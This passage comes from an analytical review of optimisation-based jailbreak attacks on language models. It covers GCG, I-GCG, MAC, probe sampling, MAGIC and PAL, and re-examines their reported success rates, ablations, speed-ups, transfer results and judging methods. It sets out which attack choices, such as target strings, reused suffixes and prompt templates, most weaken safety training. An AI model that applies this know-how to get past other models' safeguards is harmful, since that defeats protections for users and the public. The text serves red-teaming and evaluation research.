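Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) developed the same idea at about the same time and called it self-transfer in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. Their attack puts the request into a hand-written prompt template and improves a suffix by random search, keeping changes that make an opening such as "Sure" more likely. It needs the model's token probabilities but not its gradients.

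Jia and colleagues compared random search and I-GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both attacks had a 100% success rate with a reused suffix. Without one, random search dropped to 50% and I-GCG to 82%. That gap is hard to interpret, because the attacks differ in their prompts and target strings as well as in how they search.

### What each change contributes

The table collects the results that Jia and colleagues report for different combinations of the three changes on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They give no step counts or times for two of the combinations.

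| Version | ASR | Average steps | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54% | 510 | 38.3 |
| New target only | 82% | 955 | 71.6 |
| Merging only | 72% | 418 | 31.9 |
| Reused suffix only | 68% | 180 | 13.5 |
| New target and merging | 82% | – | – |
| Merging and reused suffix | 92% | – | – |
| All three | 100% | 55 | 4.2 |

On its own, the new target raises the ASR more than either of the other changes, but it nearly doubles the time. Merging adds 18 points to plain GCG and 24 points to GCG with a reused suffix. It adds nothing to GCG with the new target, though it may make that search faster. Jia and colleagues don't report results for the new target and the reused suffix together without merging. Those two changes might reach 100% by themselves, so it is unclear how much merging contributes to the complete attack.

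The reused suffix appears to save the most time, though the table exaggerates its effect. Its ASR was 68%, so 16 of the 50 runs failed. If each failed run had used 1,000 steps, the average over all 50 would be at least 320, but the reported average is 180. The failed runs must have stopped earlier, which fits the 500-step limit that Jia and colleagues describe for runs with a reused suffix. With the same limit, plain GCG would have averaged at most about 280 steps. The reused suffix alone would then save roughly a third of the steps, not the two thirds implied by the table.

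The ablation may also overstate how much reusing a suffix helps on its own. Jia and colleagues describe creating the starting suffix with I-GCG itself, including the new target and merging. If they used that suffix when testing reuse alone, the search started from a point that the other two changes had helped to find.

### The nine-fold speed-up leaves out the first suffix

Jia and colleagues report that I-GCG is nine times as fast as GCG, taking 4.2 hours instead of 38.3. But 50 requests, at an average of 55 steps each and 5.5 seconds per step, account for all 4.2 hours, leaving no time for finding the starting suffix. That search can run for up to 1,000 steps, which could add another hour and a half. The total would then be about 5.7 hours, making I-GCG 6.7 times as fast as GCG.

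The attacker has to find the starting suffix only once, so the extra time matters less as the number of requests grows. With a single request, the attacker has no earlier suffix to reuse.

The ratio also depends on GCG's step limit. With a limit of 500 steps, GCG would have needed at most about 21 hours for the same requests, five times I-GCG's 4.2 hours. It would not have solved more of them, so the difference in ASR would remain.

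### I-GCG's 100% holds for undefended models

Jia and colleagues report that I-GCG reached an ASR of 100% on every undefended open chat model they attacked. GCG had already reached 98% on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B and 92% on Mistral-7B, so I-GCG could improve little on those models. The improvement was larger on Llama 3 (from 58%), Gemma (from 62%) and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 (from 30%). On Llama-2-7B-Chat, I-GCG also succeeded on all 50 requests from each of two other collections, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, where GCG succeeded on 34% and 44%.

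The I-GCG paper also reports 100% on a red-teaming track at the NeurIPS 2023 conference, compared with 0.2% or less for the organisers' baselines. GCG was not among those baselines, and I-GCG used a 40-token suffix and a more elaborate target there, so this result is weak evidence of how much I-GCG improves on GCG.

I-GCG did much worse when the target model was defended. Its ASR was 74% when the prompt included a reminder to behave responsibly, compared with 40% for GCG, and 22% when the prompt included an example of a refusal, compared with 28% for GCG. Against Zephyr-R2D2, a model trained to resist this kind of attack, I-GCG succeeded on 12% of requests and GCG on 6%.

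### Transfer improved only slightly

Jia and colleagues also tested whether the suffixes transfer to other models, including two OpenAI models that are now several generations old. They optimised the suffixes on only Vicuna-7B in their 2024 preprint, and on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B in the 2025 conference version.

| Model attacked | GCG, preprint | I-GCG, preprint | GCG, conference version | I-GCG, conference version |
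|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10% | 22% | 86% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 4% | 20% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 26% | 52% | 62% |
| Starling-7B | 16% | 20% | 54% | 62% |

I-GCG did better than GCG in every case, but its four-point gains on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the conference version are each two more successes out of 50 requests. Between the two versions of the paper, plain GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 went from 10% to 86%, so the choice of source models, and perhaps other changes in the set-up, mattered far more for transfer than I-GCG's improvements to the search.

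## Do the reported gains hold in later tests?

Most of the gains described so far come from experiments by each method's developers. Developers of competing attacks have since published their own comparisons, and two benchmarks from 2026 have tested many attacks with the same computing budget.

### A rerun finds almost no gain in success for MAC and probe sampling

Jia and colleagues ran MAC and probe sampling as baselines for I-GCG. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, both methods reached an ASR of 56%, compared with 54% for GCG, a difference of one success in 50 requests (28 against 27). Chance can produce much larger differences, since the 95% confidence interval for 27 successes out of 50 is about 40% to 67%.

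For MAC, this fits the very small gain that Zhang and Wei found on single requests. For probe sampling, it differs greatly from the increase Zhao and colleagues reported, from 69% to 81%. Jia and colleagues used stricter judging, which may explain part of the difference.

I-GCG scored 100% in the same comparison, but MAC and probe sampling could use its new target string and reused starting suffix too.

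Probe sampling is mainly meant to make GCG faster. It can still save the attacker most of GCG's running time if it finds working suffixes as often and in about as many steps. Jia and colleagues don't report how long it took, but *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, which introduced MAGIC, does. A step took 3.4 seconds with probe sampling and 8.9 seconds with GCG. Probe sampling cut the average time per request from 76 minutes to 24, a factor of 3.1, and its ASR was 60%. MAC took 75 minutes, less than 1% faster than GCG.

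### MAGIC does well in its own tests, but the baseline is doubtful

The gradient also contains a number for the token already in each suffix position. A positive number suggests that the token is weakening the attack. MAGIC's developers tracked GCG for 1,000 steps and found that the winning candidates usually replaced tokens of this kind. MAGIC therefore changes only positions where the number is positive. If there are j such positions, each candidate changes about √j of them at once, or four tokens when j is 16.

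On 50 AdvBench requests, MAGIC reached an ASR of 74% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 54% for GCG. (The paper's introduction gives 80%, but its abstract and tables give 74%.) MAGIC needed 334 steps on average, compared with 510 for GCG, and the steps take equally long, so MAGIC was 1.5 times as fast. I-GCG's merging rule reached 72% in 418 steps, so MAGIC succeeded on only one more request.

The GCG figures, 54% and 510 steps, are identical to those Jia and colleagues had published, as are all 12 success rates that the MAGIC paper lists for GCG, MAC and probe sampling on four models. The MAGIC paper describes all its experiments as using the same hardware and code, but a fresh run would be very unlikely to average exactly 510 steps again. If the paper copied these figures, the 56% for MAC and probe sampling comes from one set of runs, not two. The comparison with GCG would also be unequal,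 because Jia and colleagues used 256 candidates per step and MAGIC used 512.

The paper also combines each way of updating the suffix with I-GCG's other two changes:

| Changes taken from I-GCG | GCG's update | I-GCG's merging | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54%, 510 steps | 72%, 418 steps | 74%, 334 steps |
| New target | 82%, 955 steps | 62%, 453 steps | 64%, 474 steps |
| Reused suffix | 68%, 64 steps | 98%, 46 steps | 100%, 40 steps |
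| Both | 80%, 158 steps | 100%, 55 steps | 100%, 23 steps |

The bottom row includes a combination missing from I-GCG's own ablation. With the new target and the reused suffix but only GCG's single-token update, the attack reached 80%, so merging seems to contribute a good deal to the complete attack's 100%.

The second row of the table above is harder to reconcile with the earlier results. It gives 62% for merging with the new target, while Jia and colleagues reported 82% for what should be the same attack. That 20-point difference is as large as MAGIC's whole gain over GCG.

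Combining methods doesn't always improve results. MAGIC reached 70% when combined with MAC and 60% when combined with probe sampling, both lower than MAGIC alone.

The disagreement is even larger for transfer. The MAGIC paper reports that, with suffixes optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco, GCG and I-GCG each succeeded on 12% of 388 requests to GPT-3.5, while MAGIC succeeded on 35%. Jia and colleagues reported 86% for GCG and 90% for I-GCG with the same two source models. The two groups may have counted successes differently. Jia and colleagues say they followed the settings of Zou and colleagues, who counted a request as solved if any of several suffixes worked.

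### On newer models, MAC is slightly ahead of GCG

Ben-Tov and Sharif's June 2026 benchmark uses four models released between 2024 and 2026: Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Each of the 14 optimisers attacked 15 requests on each model, three times per request, so its average rank by loss covers 180 runs.

PAL came first with an average rank of about 3, followed by MAC with about 3.5, while GCG had about 4.5. PAL is a variant of GCG for models whose gradients the attacker can't see, so it normally uses gradients from another model, but in the benchmark it used the target's own. It also samples candidates slightly differently from GCG and evaluates only 128 per step.

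To decide which differences are significant, Ben-Tov and Sharif used a Nemenyi test. Two average ranks differ significantly if the gap between them exceeds the critical difference

CD = q √(K(K + 1) / 6N)

where K is the number of optimisers, N is the number of runs, and q is a constant that depends on K and the significance level. With K = 14, N = 180 and q ≈ 3.35 for the 5% level, CD is 1.48. PAL's lead over GCG is large enough, but MAC's lead of about 1 is not.

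The test is strict because it limits false positives across all 91 pairs of optimisers. For a single pair chosen in advance, the threshold would be about 0.86, and MAC's lead would exceed it. However, both thresholds are calculated as if all 180 runs were independent, which is wrong because three runs on the same request are related.

Even if the lead is real, momentum may not be the cause. MAC evaluated 256 candidates per step and GCG 512, so MAC could take nearly twice as many steps within the same budget. Ben-Tov and Sharif built an optimiser that adds MAC's momentum to PAL's settings, which allows a closer test of momentum. Its average rank was 3.26, compared with 3.49 for PAL, a gap far below the critical difference. GCG and the gradient-free RAL also nearly tied, which suggests that a better gradient wouldn't help an attacker much.

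The ranking by loss agrees well with a ranking by how harmful the models' replies were, as scored by StrongREJECT, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the list includes some very weak optimisers, which any measure would put near the bottom, so the correlation is weaker evidence for the order at the top.

Short tests are less reliable. At a thirtieth of the full budget, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.58 with the final one. This is a reason for caution about the original MAC experiments, which stopped after about 20 steps. However, MAC stayed in the top three at every budget Ben-Tov and Sharif examined. MAC also had a better average rank than GCG (2.48 to 3.14) on a different task, planting text that a search system will rank highly, but the difference was again too small to be significant.

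Probe sampling, ACG and I-GCG are not among the 14 optimisers.

### The target string and starting point can matter more than the optimiser

In a separate experiment on Gemma 3, Ben-Tov and Sharif kept MAC as the optimiser and changed one other part of the attack at a time. They optimised each suffix on one request and scored it on 100 others.

The median score rose by a factor of more than 1.5 when the target string was the start of a reply from a copy of Gemma 3 that no longer refuses requests, instead of a standard opening. Starting the search from a handwritten jailbreak instead of random tokens more than doubled the median, though the results varied more from run to run. Several changes to the loss function brought no consistent improvement.

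These results support I-GCG's premise that the usual target and starting suffix limit the attack. They don't test I-GCG's replacements, because Ben-Tov and Sharif tried neither the clause it adds to the target nor a starting suffix reused from another request.

A handwritten prompt template from Andriushchenko and colleagues had the largest effect. It scored 72% with just a row of exclamation marks in place of the optimised suffix, and optimising the suffix added at most about six points. An experiment with such a template would show hardly any difference between good and poor optimisers.

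### Tuning improves GCG more than most new methods do

*Claudini* compares 33 earlier attacks on five models, with 10¹⁷ FLOPs per run. Each attack searches for a 15-token suffix that makes the model output ten random tokens, with no harmful request involved. The test therefore measures only how well an attack searches, not any advantage from a better target string. The paper is mainly about attacks that AI agents design, and the best of these reached a lower average loss than any of the earlier methods.

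The "I-GCG" in its tables comes from *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, a 2024 paper by Qizhang Li and three co-authors, and changes how the attack computes the gradient. It has an average loss of 3.43, among the lowest of the 33. The merging rule by Jia and colleagues appears as "MC-GCG", without the new target or the reused suffix.

The table gives average losses before and after tuning. The last column counts the models on which each method beat GCG before tuning.

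| Method | Loss, default settings | Loss, tuned | Models on which it beat GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 | 4 of 5 |
| I-GCG's merging rule | 3.88 | 3.20 | 4 of 5 |
| Probe sampling | 4.10 | – | 4 of 5 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 | – |
| MAGIC | 5.18 | 4.56 | 1 of 5 |
| ACG | 6.43 | – | 0 of 5 |

The losses appear to be averages per target token. If so, the model typically gives each target token a probability of about 1.2% under GCG (loss 4.43) and about 2.1% under MAC (loss 3.85). Both probabilities are far too low for the model to produce all ten tokens reliably, so MAC's lower loss does not necessarily mean more successful jailbreaks.

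With default settings, MAC, merging and probe sampling all do somewhat better than GCG. Probe sampling's advantage is surprisingly small on Llama 2, with a loss of 4.12 compared with GCG's 4.15. Zhao and colleagues found that it needs only a fifth of the FLOPs per step on the chat version of that model, so it should have had time for many more steps. The extra steps may have achieved little, or a draft model may be a worse guide when the target is random text.

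MAGIC and ACG did worse than GCG, possibly because they replace several tokens at once without checking, as the merging rule does, whether a single replacement would do better.

The researchers then tuned 25 of the methods with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings. They ran 100 trials of each method on one model, Qwen-2.5-7B. They left out probe sampling because tuning it would also have meant trying different draft models. The table has no tuned figure for ACG because they ran only the 12 best tuned methods on all five models.

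Tuning cut GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, lower than MAC, merging or probe sampling achieved with default settings. A new method can therefore look better than GCG only because its developers chose its settings carefully and left GCG's alone. Once both were tuned, the merging rule's lead over GCG shrank from 0.55 to 0.06. MAC kept a lead of 0.52. This is better evidence for momentum than the benchmark by Ben-Tov and Sharif, if the tuning also let GCG use a smaller batch. However, the losses vary a lot between targets, with standard deviations of around 1 or more on most models.

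Settings tuned on one model may not suit others. After tuning, ADC (the attack by Hu and colleagues) improved from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen-2.5-7B, but its average over the five models worsened from 4.47 to 6.03.

### Keyword checks overstate success

The choice of judge can change an ASR by more than any of these improvements do. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, judged GCG's results with both a refusal-phrase check and GPT-4o. On AdvBench requests, the ASR against Qwen2.5-0.5B was 93.3% by the phrase check and 62.6% by GPT-4o. Against Llama-3.2-1B, it was 68.7% and 39.9%.

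This error has no fixed correction. When the requests asked Llama-3.2-1B for harmful code, the gap between the judges was 17 points instead of 29. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, the phrase check was useless because the model rarely used the listed phrases when it refused.

The choice of judge can also change which attack looks better. Tan and colleagues tested a version of GCG that chooses tokens and suffixes partly at random, as in simulated annealing. On Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the ASR from 68.7% to 73.6% when measured with the phrase check, but lowered it from 39.9% to 37.8% when judged by GPT-4o. Both changes are within the variation between runs, but they show how a small gain measured with a phrase check can disappear under another judge. The original results for MAC and probe sampling both depend on phrase checks.

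GPT-4o is also an imperfect judge. The prompt Tan and colleagues print for it contains the attacked model's reply but not the request, so GPT-4o can identify harmful text but can't assess whether it answers the request.

### Much of the evidence comes from one old model

On GPT-OSS-20B, only 4.0% of GCG's attacks on AdvBench requests succeeded, with GPT-4o as the judge. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack, but their three models come from different companies and differ in much more than size. Their search was also short, with 100 candidates per step for what appear to be 200 steps. That is 20,000 evaluations, about 8% of GCG's usual maximum, so a longer search might have succeeded more often.

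The comparisons of success rates on older models have the opposite problem, because GCG already succeeded on nearly every request to Vicuna, Guanaco and Mistral in the tests by Jia and colleagues. GCG failed often enough to show differences between the methods only on Llama-2-7B-Chat, released in 2023. The figures for MAC, probe sampling, merging and MAGIC all come from about 50 requests to that one model.
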